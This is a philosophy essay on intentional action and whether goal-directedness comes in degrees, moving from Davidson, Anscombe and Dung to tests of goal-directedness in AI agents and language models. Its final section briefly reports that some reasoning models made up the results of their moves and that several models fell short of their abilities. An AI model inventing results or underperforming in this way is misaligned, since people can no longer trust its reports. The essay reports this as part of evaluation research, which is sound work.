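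Davidson said that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of saying what that way was. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends him on this point. If we could list conditions that guaranteed an intentional action, we would have a strict law connecting mental states with bodily movements, and Davidson thought there were no such laws.

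Keil examines several attempts to rule out deviant causal chains. Myles Brand requires that nothing come between the mental cause and the start of the bodily process. That excludes the climber's attack of nerves, but Keil thinks it also excludes many ordinary actions. Alvin Goldman leaves it to neuroscientists to describe the normal route from desires to movements. Keil replies that nature contains no division between normal and deviant causal chains, just as it contains none between a medicine's main effect and its side effects. Scientists could look for a physical difference only after someone had decided which cases were deviant.

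Adding the agent's plan does not remove the difficulty either. Hardly anything happens exactly as people plan it, and a plan leaves most details open, just as a novelist may leave open whether a heroine has a mole on her shoulder. The gunman, for example, had no plan about pigs that the stampede could violate.

More recent proposals differ about whether the theory is worth saving. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, thinks that well-known cases of deviance break a rule of proportionality between causes and effects. Roughly, a cause should include what matters to the effect and leave out what does not. In the climber's case, one might say that any equally frightening thought would have loosened his grip, so it did not matter that he wanted to be rid of the man. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends that we stop trying to save the theory and start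 from the idea that an agent controls what she does.

The climber seems to lack control. If the rope had stuck to his glove, a man who was letting go on purpose would have opened his fingers wider, but this climber would not have. Harry Frankfurt and others therefore require that the desire keep guiding the movement, as the error signal guides a torpedo. Keil objects that a causal theorist cannot appeal to control by the agent, because that is part of what the theory was supposed to explain. If control means only feedback inside the agent, it is too broad, because a woman's pupils widen in dim light through a kind of feedback, but she does not widen them intentionally.

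A causal theorist can answer that the feedback must adjust the movement to fit what the agent intends, which would rule out both the pupils and the climber's hands. But in this version of the theory, an intention both starts a movement and serves as a standard for correcting it, much as the shopper's list does.

Someone who follows Anscombe will say that the climber has no reason to give for loosening his grip. If asked why he did it, he can only say that the thought frightened him. This is like saying "I was startled" to explain knocking a cup off a table, which Anscombe distinguishes from giving a reason. The loosening led to what he wanted, but he did not loosen his grip in order to get it, so the loosening was not a stage of anything he was doing.

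This description is right, but a critic may say that it only restates the verdict without explaining what is different about a climber who lets go on purpose. Anscombe's defender can reply that this climber understands opening his fingers as a way to be rid of the man and will adjust them accordingly. The two sides are then closer than they first appear, but they still disagree about whether that understanding is a separate cause of the movement or part of what the climber is doing.

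*Deviant Formal Causation (2011)* argues that Anscombe's followers face a similar problem, because an agent's practical thought can fail to match her action. A man might sincerely believe that he visits his rich aunt to keep her company, but stop visiting the day she changes her will. If his understanding alone determined what he was doing, he was visiting her out of kindness. That is hard to believe, so something else must help determine it. One could reply that he deceived himself, and that the timing shows his real understanding. But then he would have to find out what he was doing by observing his own behaviour, as the detective does.

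### Ten carbon copies

Davidson also gave an example of someone who acts intentionally without knowing what he is doing. A man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten copies with carbon paper, which transfers the marks of his pen to the sheets underneath. He doubts that the pressure will reach the bottom sheet. If it does, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing he was making them. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, describes Davidson's paper as the most influential criticism of Anscombe's claim that agents know what they are intentionally doing.

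The man knows he is writing and pressing hard, but Anscombe's claim also covers making ten copies. A better reply is that people can know what they are doing before they know whether they will finish it. A woman can know that she is crossing a road even if a car might stop her halfway. This reply works for the copier if he can check the bottom sheet and go over the faint words again. It doesn't work if he has only one chance, because each stroke either marks the tenth sheet or doesn't. If his strokes don't mark it, he is making nine copies rather than being partway through making ten.

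So the example does refute the claim that agents always know what they are intentionally doing, at least when they have only one try. *Practical Knowledge* accepts that such knowledge is not strictly necessary. But the man's understanding still matters. Someone who pressed hard because he was angry might also produce ten copies, but not intentionally, because he would not understand the pressure as a means to the copies. The man in the example does understand it that way, and he can do so without being sure that it will work.

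### When the means fail

A person who presses the call button of a broken lift is trying to call the lift but is not calling it. He presses the button because he thinks it will bring the lift, yet pressing it is not a stage of the lift's arrival, since no lift is coming. Such failures count against the claim that every means is a stage in its end coming about. A means is at most a stage of what the agent is trying to do.

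Anscombe considers a man who directs a building project without seeing it. If the builders ignore his orders, there may be no wall where he believes there is one. As when a shopper departs from his shopping list, the mistake is in what was done, not in the plan. But this only identifies what needs correcting. The man's belief about the wall is still false, so it isn't knowledge.

Crandell (2021), in *Action and the Actuality of Reason*, thinks Hegel would find a deeper fault here. On Anscombe's account, an agent has practical knowledge of what she is doing, but she has to rely on observation or reports to know that she has done it. The finished end is then always beyond her practical knowledge, and the endless chain of means begins again. Drawing on Hegel, Crandell answers that an agent knows she has succeeded when she can use what she has made to carry on her activity. A carpenter, for example,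 knows she has built a workbench when she can plane the next plank on it.

That fits a carpenter better than the man at the pump, who may be far away when anyone drinks the water. Crandell is right that using a thing differs from inspecting it, but even the carpenter depends on her senses to learn that she has succeeded, as when she feels whether the bench wobbles.

### Means that the agent regrets

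A woman sells her grandmother's ring to pay for her son's operation. She hates selling it and would gladly have borrowed the money instead. This might seem to show that her son's recovery is not fully present in the sale, since if it were, she should welcome the sale as she welcomes the recovery.

Anscombe can accept all of this, because the order of means and ends concerns what the woman is doing and why, not whether she likes it. Her regret does not make the sale any less intentional. She sold the ring to get the money, so she cannot say that she merely knew the sale would happen, as the man at the pump says of the poisoning. But the example limits the unity of means and end. Maraguat's summary of Hegel's view, "the means is the end", cannot apply to the ring, which she would have kept if the bank had lent her the money.

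### Plans that take months

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that Davidson's theory suits quick actions, such as flicking a switch, better than long projects. Someone who decides in January to spend a week in August at Daytona Beach can stop comparing resorts, because the decision settles the question. It also helps her coordinate other things, such as booking a hotel. Bratman concluded that such intentions are not just desires or judgements about what would be good.

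On Michael Thompson's approach, the decision, the booking and the journey are phases of a single activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same idea to making an omelette, from deciding to make it and buying milk to putting it on a plate. It reports the view that any line between intending and doing is largely arbitrary. Sergio Tenenbaum supports this view by arguing that the same rational requirements apply at every stage. A woman who books the hotel and then agrees to work that week has made much the same mistake as a cook who breaks her eggs and then pours them down the sink.

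The critics who see a real break between planning and doing also have a point. In January the woman can say that she is going to Daytona Beach in August, but not that she is on her way. If she changes her mind before booking anything, she has abandoned only a plan, because she had not begun the journey. A plan can be continuous with an action without already being that action, so in January her end is present mainly as something she has in mind.

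### Acting without thinking

Aristotle thought that a skilled person need not deliberate. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, Butcher Ding reaches such harmony with his work that he seems to stop thinking about it. If he has nothing in mind except the next cut, it is hard to see how his understanding of means and ends could help make his action what it is.

Anscombe has a good answer, which is that the series of reasons describes an order in the action, not a sequence of thoughts. She says it would be absurd to set out the reasoning in full every time someone acts. If someone stops him, Butcher Ding only needs to be able to say what he is doing and why. Michael Thompson could say the same about the woman who pushes the stone.

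A cat stalking a bird cannot say anything of the kind. Yet its crouching is a stage of the stalking, and if the bird hops left, the cat turns to follow. Anscombe does not deny that the cat has an intention. She thinks that "intentional" refers to a form of description, and we naturally describe the cat this way when we say it is crouching because it is stalking the bird. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly separates purposeful activity, such as the movements of a spider, from the intentional actions of people.

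So a means can be a stage of reaching an end even if the agent has no concept of means or ends. The claim that the agent's understanding helps to make the action what it is must therefore apply only to agents who can answer the question "Why?" There is a further dispute about whether this ability adds to what people share with cats or changes all of it. But it does let people do something the cat cannot. If someone tells the man at the pump that the family moved out yesterday, he can stop pumping before he has seen the empty house.

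## Does goal-directedness come in degrees?

Someone might say that a cook is more goal-directed than a cat, a cat more than a bacterium, and a bacterium more than a thermostat. She may mean that goal-directedness is a single quantity, like temperature. She may instead mean that it has several dimensions, like physical fitness. A runner has more stamina than a weightlifter but less strength, and neither has to be fitter overall. Or she may mean that there are distinct kinds of goal-directedness in a fixed order, just as a gold medal ranks above a silver one without being a larger amount of the same thing.

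If goal-directedness is one quantity, we can compare any two systems. If it has several dimensions, some pairs of systems can't be ranked. If it comes in ranked kinds, a system could improve without limit but never reach the next kind. The table gives rough judgements about six familiar examples.

| System | Does it return to its course? | Does it take account of past or future? | Does it start by itself? | Is the means part of the end? |
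|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No | It has no clear end |
| Watch | No | No | No | No, the end is the wearer's |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, once someone sets it | No, the heater is separate from the warmth |
| Bacterium | Yes, but weakly | A few seconds of the past | Yes | Largely, since swimming feeds the body that swims |
| Cook | Yes | Years of both | Yes | Partly, since the eggs stay in the omelette |
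| AI agent | Yes | Many steps ahead | Usually only when given a task | That depends on whether it aims at good software or passed tests |

The marble returns to its course more reliably than the bacterium but scores poorly in every other column. The AI agent plans further ahead than the bacterium, but it usually waits for a user before acting.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the two traditional signs of a goal into numbers. They measure persistence by how much more often something moves towards its goal than chance would predict:

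$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}.$$

*N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that go towards the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would go towards it if the thing moved at random. Random movement scores 0, and something that always moves towards its goal scores 1. In open space *R* is usually a half, but it changes near a wall because the wall limits where a random mover can go.

One way to measure plasticity is to plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and divide 1 by the slope of the line. Something that always goes straight to its goal scores 1. If starting a centimetre further away adds two centimetres to the path, the score is 0.5.

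They applied both measures to films of the bacterium *E. coli* in a channel where an attractive chemical was more concentrated towards one end. In one typical stretch, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) were towards that end, which gives a persistence of only 0.045. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on which line across the channel they treated as the goal.

They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one fingertip along the lines of a grid. He did this 40 times. Within about 10 centimetres of the source, where he could usually feel the heat, his persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. Further away it was mostly below 0.3. His plasticity was about 0.18, much lower than the bacterium's.

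Lee and McShea give this comparison little weight because the tasks were so different. The person often had to search before he could feel anything. The grid also lowered his score, since a source three steps across and four steps up is five units away in a straight line but takes at least seven steps to reach. The change in the person's persistence is better evidence, because it shows that someone's behaviour can be more or less goal-directed within one task.

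The results led Lee and McShea to doubt that they were measuring a single quantity. They imagine one person who always works towards a goal but moves in tiny zigzags, so he is persistent but takes a very long path. Another rarely thinks about the goal but makes great progress when she does. If neither is more goal-directed overall, goal-directedness has at least two dimensions.

The marble also scores surprisingly well. If drag proportional to its speed makes each swing carry it four-fifths as far as the one before, it spends about 52.3 per cent of its time rolling towards the bottom, so its persistence is 0.045, the same as the bacterium's. In a bowl of thick syrup, it would creep straight to the bottom and score 1 on both measures, better than the person did.

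Lee and McShea can reply that they designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. This is a fair defence. But their scale starts at random movement and has no cut-off for goal-directedness, though they allow that someone might find one. So we need some other reason to apply it to the bacterium and not to the marble.

### How far ahead a system looks

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose a different quantity, which would rank the marble very low. They use the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that treats a system as if it had a model of its surroundings and were trying to avoid being surprised by them. Free energy is

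$$F = -\log P(o \mid m) + \mathrm{KL}\left[\,Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o, m)\,\right],$$

where *o* is what the system senses, *m* is its model, *s* stands for the hidden states of the world that cause what it senses, and *Q* is its estimate of those states. The logarithm measures surprise, which is high when the model made *o* improbable. The KL term measures how far the estimate is from the best one the model allows. It is never negative, so a system that lowers its free energy also lowers the limit on how surprised it can be. Someone who feels too warm can do this by concluding that the day is hot, or by moving into the shade.

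Beni and Friston think that even a cooling cup of tea fits a description of this kind. But the tea's next temperature depends only on how much warmer it is now than the room. They say much the same about evolution, since natural selection acts on the organisms that exist, regardless of which ones will do well later.

A woman about to drink tea can consider what would happen if she added cold milk, or take a small sip to find out how hot it is. Her model includes the consequences of actions she has not taken, so she can choose the action with the lowest *expected* free energy. This is roughly how far she expects the outcome to fall short of what she prefers, minus how much she expects to learn. Beni and Friston grade agency by temporal depth, which is how far a model extends into the past and future. The tea has no temporal depth, so it ranks lowest. Agency in the full sense begins when a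 system can model the results of its own possible actions.

A system that looks further ahead is not obviously more goal-directed. A chess program may examine a position twenty moves away, while a father who pulls his child out of the road thinks only about the next second. Beni and Friston can reply that depth concerns what a system is able to model, and the father is also able to plan for his child's education. This is a good answer about the father, but it makes depth a measure of one ability that goal-directed systems use, not of how strongly they pursue what they foresee.

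### Five dimensions of agency

The philosopher Leonard Dung accepts that no single measure is enough. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), he describes each system by a profile with five dimensions.

1. Goal-directedness is seeking certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance. Dung attributes a little of it to every living thing and to a chess program, but none to a pocket calculator.
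2. Autonomy is acting without a prompt from someone else and, at a higher level, relying on learning more than on what a designer built in.
3. Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else's help. A language model that only produces text has none, because a person must act on the text.
4. Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time. It requires having learnt that some things are worth doing for what they make possible later.
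5. Intentionality is acting for reasons. According to Dung, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them.

Each dimension has its own degrees. Goal-directedness, for example, can be habitual or can depend on what an action will bring about. Psychologists test this with rats that have learnt to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, they feed the rats that food and then make them ill. Later they let the rats press the lever again, but give them no food. A rat that presses less than before has apparently taken the food's lost value into account, while one that presses just as much is acting out of habit.

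Dung regards a minimum of goal-directedness as necessary for the other four dimensions of agency. A robot that chose its movements at random might start by itself and knock things over, but it would not be pursuing anything. This minimum is the only threshold in his account. Above it, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. A cook has more agency than a bacterium by this rule. The rule may not rank a bacterium against an AI agent, because the AI agent plans better but the bacterium doesn't need a prompt. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) similarly recommends treating agency as having several dimensions, each more or less developed, instead of looking for one correct definition.

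Efficacy is the most doubtful of the five. If an engineer withdraws an AI agent's permission to run code, its efficacy drops although nothing in the agent has changed. Dung also accepts that a woman with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has less agency than she would otherwise have. Her profile shows exactly what she has lost and that she still scores high on everything else, but his rule for "more agency" ranks her below a similar person who can move. Many people would say that she is just as much an agent but has fewer ways to act.

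### Bosanquet on purpose and unity

A system can score low on most of these dimensions even if its means and end are closely joined, as they are in a bacterium. The British idealist Bernard Bosanquet thought this kind of unity mattered more than conscious purpose. In *The Teleology of Finite Consciousness*, one of his 1911 Gifford lectures, he argues that people separate means from ends because their resources are limited, and that they accept a means only because they cannot get what they want without it.

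Means and end are harder to separate once we count all the time and money that the end takes. Bosanquet says that an end turns out to be "not a point, but a line". A couple, for example, may spend a year planning their wedding and three more paying for it. The wedding they want comes between the two, and they may have enjoyed the planning for its own sake.

Bosanquet also distinguishes satiety from satisfaction. A hungry man reaches satiety when he has eaten enough and has no more reason to eat. A woman enjoying a painting feels satisfaction, which is complete at every moment, like seeing in Aristotle's example. Bosanquet concludes that a thing's value depends on how well its parts fit together as a whole, not on whether somebody wants it or whether it comes last.

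Bosanquet thinks purpose is a poor mark of what is most unified. An orchid puts gum on its pollen masses, which helps insects carry them, although it has no plan. The leader of a Greek colony in Ionia, he says, helped prepare the way for Christianity but had no more idea of this than a coral insect has of a reef. His scale of unity has no threshold, since he finds some unity even in the curl of a wave, though only reality as a whole has it completely.

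The colony example shows that this kind of unity is easy to find where nothing is directed at an end. Greek colonies also helped prepare the way for many things that nobody values, and a historian can always trace a path to whatever happened later. Bosanquet could reply that he is asking what is worth wanting, which is a different question from what guides behaviour, since people pursue many worthless things on purpose. But then his scale, like the unity McTaggart described, does not measure goal-directedness.

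### Dewey on means that remain in the result

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the American pragmatist John Dewey held that "end" and "means" are names for the same series of acts, seen from an earlier or a later point. An end that doesn't help someone decide what to do next is only a wish. A man who wants to stand up straight, for example, has to find some other act he can perform now that will change how he stands, because thinking about good posture won't do it.

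In *Art as Experience* (1934), Dewey distinguishes means that we could replace from means that stay in the result, as colours stay in a painting. The same activity can be closer to one kind or the other. A student who learns chemistry only to pass an exam would be just as happy to have the answers in advance, but if she wants to understand chemistry, what she learns is part of what she achieves. There is no threshold between the two kinds, and at the lowest end is drudgery that someone would give up at once if she could get the result without it.

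Some means should count as separate from their ends. A patient wants healthy teeth, for example, and would gladly do without the drilling. Dewey can answer that he never denied this, and that he was mainly arguing that nobody can judge an end without considering what it takes to reach it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he uses Charles Lamb's comic story about people who discover roast pork when a house burns down, and then keep burning down houses to get more. The pork is delicious, but not worth the loss of a house. Dewey is right about how to choose ends, but his argument does not make the means part of the end, because a patient who thinks the drilling is worthwhile would still rather avoid it.

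### Korsgaard on being fully an agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard asks how far an action unifies the person who performs it. *Constructing Our Moral World* (Fyfe, 2023), which defends the theory of agency behind Korsgaard's ethics, gives one reason to ask this. If a desire and a belief cause someone's arm to move, as the causal theory of action holds, it is hard to see what the person herself contributes. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

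In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that a movement is an action if it comes from the agent as a whole and not merely from some force in her. A hiccup is not an action because it is not something the person does. People make themselves into a whole by acting on principles, and they can do this more or less well. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a defective one. Similarly, a man who always follows his strongest desire still acts, but he may spend the afternoon undoing what he did in the morning. Korsgaard takes the example of this man from Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city that can have a better or worse constitution.

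A gangster who organises his whole life around his gang seems more unified than an honest woman who is torn between her work and her family. Korsgaard would say his unity depends on luck, because it will break down if his loyalties ever conflict. She thinks only moral principles can keep a person unified whatever happens. Her argument may be right about most gangsters, but it is less convincing for one who cares only about the gang.

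A different objection is that someone could decline to be an agent in Korsgaard's sense and instead be a "shmagent", who does much the same things without aiming at unity. In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2024) raises objections of this kind against attempts to base norms of rationality on what it takes to be an agent. Korsgaard replies that people cannot avoid choosing what to do, so they cannot opt out of being agents. Even if that reply fails, the objection only challenges whether people ought to unify themselves, and some actions could still unify them better than others.

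### Is reason added to animal agency?

If human beings are agents of a different kind from other animals, there may be no common scale for comparing their goal-directedness. The philosopher Matthew Boyle has argued for such a difference. His *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016) criticises theories that first explain perceiving and desiring without mentioning reason, then add a separate ability to monitor and regulate beliefs and actions. On the rival view, which he calls transformative, being rational changes what it is for a person to perceive and desire.

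Learning to read roughly illustrates the difference. Someone who reads English can hardly look at a stop sign without seeing the word, whereas before she learnt to read she saw only shapes. A transformative theorist could say that learning to read has changed how she sees the sign, while an additive theorist could say that she sees the same shapes as before and now also interprets them.

Boyle thinks that additive theories have a problem like the one Descartes had in explaining how a mind could affect a body. Suppose a cook's hunger is only an urge, the same as a cat's. She can notice the urge and resist it or give in, but it is unclear why she should see it as a *reason* to eat. If being hungry already involves seeing food as worth having, reason is involved in the hunger itself. An additive theorist can reply that she learns to treat some urges as reasons because acting on them usually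 goes well. That explains why she trusts her hunger, but perhaps not why food seems worth eating before she has thought about it.

*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, the abstract of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, objects that the view has an unacceptable consequence for animals. The speaker argues that if animals do not perceive in precisely the sense that people do, they do not perceive at all. A transformative theorist can answer that one word may cover two different ways of doing something. A trout moves by swimming and an eagle by flying, but both really move. This reply works if the theorist can also say what human and animal perception have in common, as we can say that swimming and flying are both ways of changing place.

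Additive theories fit easily with gradual change because their lowest case is an animal that perceives and wants things but cannot reflect on them, and the ability to reflect could grow a little at a time. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that animals can act for reasons of their own without having the concept of a reason, which suggests that there are cases in between. An animal can try one means, fail, and try another for the same end. A cat seems to do this when it finds a door shut and goes round to the window, although it could not explain why.

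On the transformative view, a cat that got better at finding ways into the house would come no closer to having reasons in the human sense. But there may be more than one step between the cat and the cook. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, finds an additive element in Boyle's later work, where every human mind has basic self-awareness but the ability to reflect is a further accomplishment. A small child might then have a human kind of mind before she can think about her reasons.

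Degrees are also possible within a kind. McLear (2022) distinguishes having a capacity for rational activity from exercising it in a particular way. A cook who is tired and distracted may put salt in the custard instead of sugar. She has acted less rationally than usual, but she is no closer to being a nonrational animal, because she can see her mistake when someone asks why she did it.

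## How can one test whether an AI system is pursuing a goal?

Asking an AI agent what it is trying to do is less reliable than asking a person, because a language model can write a plausible answer whether or not it describes what guides the agent's behaviour. Researchers have therefore tried to test for goals by examining what a system does and, more recently, what happens inside it. Most of these tests start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

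### The intentional stance

Dennett thought that people predict what things will do in three main ways. On the physical stance, they use the laws of physics and what they know about the thing's make-up. On the design stance, they assume that it will work as its maker intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. On the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it believes will get it what it wants. Someone playing chess against a computer cannot work out what its circuits will do, but can predict that it will move its queen out of danger.

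According to Dennett, a system has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably in many circumstances. Philosophers have disputed whether such goals are real or only useful descriptions. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement on Earth from physics alone. In his example, a woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. She can predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians could predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but they would not see that the pair would also have arrived with wine if the usual road had been closed.

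In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett said that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the facts more briefly than by listing them one by one. He accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, with no further fact to show which was right. Realists such as Jerry Fodor held instead that a goal is an inner state that represents what the agent wants and helps to cause what it does. If they are right, behaviour is only indirect evidence of a goal, and anyone testing for one must eventually look inside the system.

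### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares the hypothesis that a system is a "device", which follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an "agent", which does what best serves some goal.

Three examples come from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The third example is a game-playing computer. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a vast list of numbers, whereas "it wants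 to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The marble in the bowl belongs with the stone, since wanting to be at the bottom would not explain why it rolls past the bottom.

To compare the hypotheses, Orseau and colleagues give each a probability of one half and then use Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

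Here *M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals an agent might have, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is its probability averaged over all the devices.

In one test world, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so more than 100 trillion devices are possible.

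Suppose that the red balloon is straight ahead and the triangle moves ten squares towards it across empty ground. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that an agent that wants the red balloon would do this is 1/11, because we do not know in advance how often it makes mistakes. Red is one of four possible goals, so *M<sub>g</sub>* is at least 1/44. For the devices, *M<sub>d</sub>* is 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least about 87 per cent.

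That probability is surprisingly high, since a device that keeps going whenever the way is clear would have made the same ten moves. The device is the less probable explanation because it is one of a huge number of possible devices, while there are only four possible goals. If there had been forty possible goals, and only the red balloon fitted the moves, the probability would have been 39 per cent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's prior assumptions, and they call it a subjective probability.

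### What if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed testing for agency by asking what a system would do if its actions affected the world differently. They objected that a test which considers only what a system actually does might mistake a rock for an agent because it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be no different if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

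The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It goes where it intends three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, and if it steps left, it gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time. These two figures swap if an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, or if she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that steps right to get the cheese should start stepping left after either change, once it has had enough trials to learn about the change.

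This test is harder for a thermostat to pass than the earlier ones. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, and the room will get colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by receiving rewards. The training process adapts to the consequences of actions, but the finished program, whose settings no longer change, generally does not.

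A language model agent is a less clear case. Its settings are also fixed while it works, but it reads the results of its own commands. If the command for moving a file started to copy it instead, the agent might notice and delete the original. It can therefore pass the test only if the change shows up in what it reads, and experimenters would have to try many such changes before concluding that it adapts in general.

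### How much better does a goal predict behaviour?

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to mark certain facts, such as how slippery the ice is, as ones the mouse could adapt to. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the same mouse counts as an agent only if the researcher marks those facts in her model. To get a measure that avoids this problem and comes in degrees, they returned to Dennett's idea that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does.

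Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and then moves left or right. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a utility function, which is a rule for how good each outcome is. Here it gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each possible rate of success, find the behaviour that achieves this rate and is otherwise as random as possible. This covers poor optimisers as well as perfect ones and assumes nothing else about the mouse.
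3. Among these behaviours, choose the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Work out how much better it predicts than a random guess would.

If the mouse takes the cheese with probability *p*, the best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of *p*, and the score is

$$p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p) + \log 2.$$

With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats, and one coin toss carries 0.69 nats of information. A mouse that takes the cheese half the time scores 0, because a random guess predicts its behaviour just as well. If it takes the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the first two terms are about −0.095 and −0.230, and adding 0.693 gives about 0.37. A mouse that always takes it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. MacDermott and colleagues give 0.69 for that mouse and 0.19 for one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

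A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the assumption that it cares about the cheese predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative when behaviour does worse than chance. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks. A mouse that makes ten choices like this one can score 6.9, but it does not want cheese ten times as much. The extra choices only give an observer more opportunities to see that it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the amount of evidence for a goal.

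Researchers tested the measure in a simulated world of forty squares, where the wind sometimes blows the player towards a cliff. When a program searched for the utility function that best fitted the player's behaviour, the score was 26.1 if a tenth of the moves were random and 0.09 if nine tenths were. Another experiment made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. A perfect player's score for the goal it had been given fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more ways of playing now succeed and success is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed between 32 and 36 when the program searched for the best-fitting goal, because the player always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal than the one it had been given predicted its moves better.

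The thermostat scores as well on this measure as the perfect mouse, since it always switches the heater the right way. The marble's score depends on the bowl. If we treat the direction it rolls as a choice, a marble that spends 52.3 per cent of its time rolling towards the bottom scores about 0.001 nats, while one that creeps straight down through thick syrup scores 0.69. The measure cannot exclude the marble, because someone must decide beforehand what counts as a choice.

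MacDermott and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with language models. We can perfectly predict any system that always responds to the same input in the same way by supposing that its goal is to produce exactly those responses, so measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it writes would be pointless. The goal we test for must be something beyond the text, such as whether a program runs or what a reader comes to believe.

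### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese badly and still miss it. If we judge its goal by its success, we mistake a lack of ability for a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

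$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result at full ability} - \text{random result}}.$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. The model can measure blocks well enough to average 17, but it actually averages 16.5. Its score is its improvement over random choice, 1.5 centimetres, divided by the improvement it was capable of, 2 centimetres, which gives 0.75. A model that measures badly would still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring ability allowed.

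The difficult part is finding out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. They first asked the model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. Then they ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the blocks that seemed tallest. They used the same method for three harder tasks, in which the model had to divide blocks between two towers of nearly equal height, build the towers while some of its moves went wrong at random, or do all of this without knowing the heights.

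The tests covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with each task run 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of what they could do, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 centimetres, although no block was that tall. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but started building without doing so.

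The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task. This order also differed from a ranking by ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to decide which towers to build. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

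A model might also score low because it loses track of a long conversation. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a conversation at least as long. The models generally did better this way than when they had to do the whole task by themselves, so length is not the main reason for low scores. The models might also have had other aims, such as keeping answers short and finishing quickly, which their training may have taught them. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those aims very well. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and claim only to measure how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

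Even a simple system can score high. A thermostat would presumably score 1, because it switches the heater just as well in a busy household as on a test bench. The measure is most useful for comparing systems that can do less than their best. The eight models tested are now old, and Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models systematically because these often made up the results of their moves.

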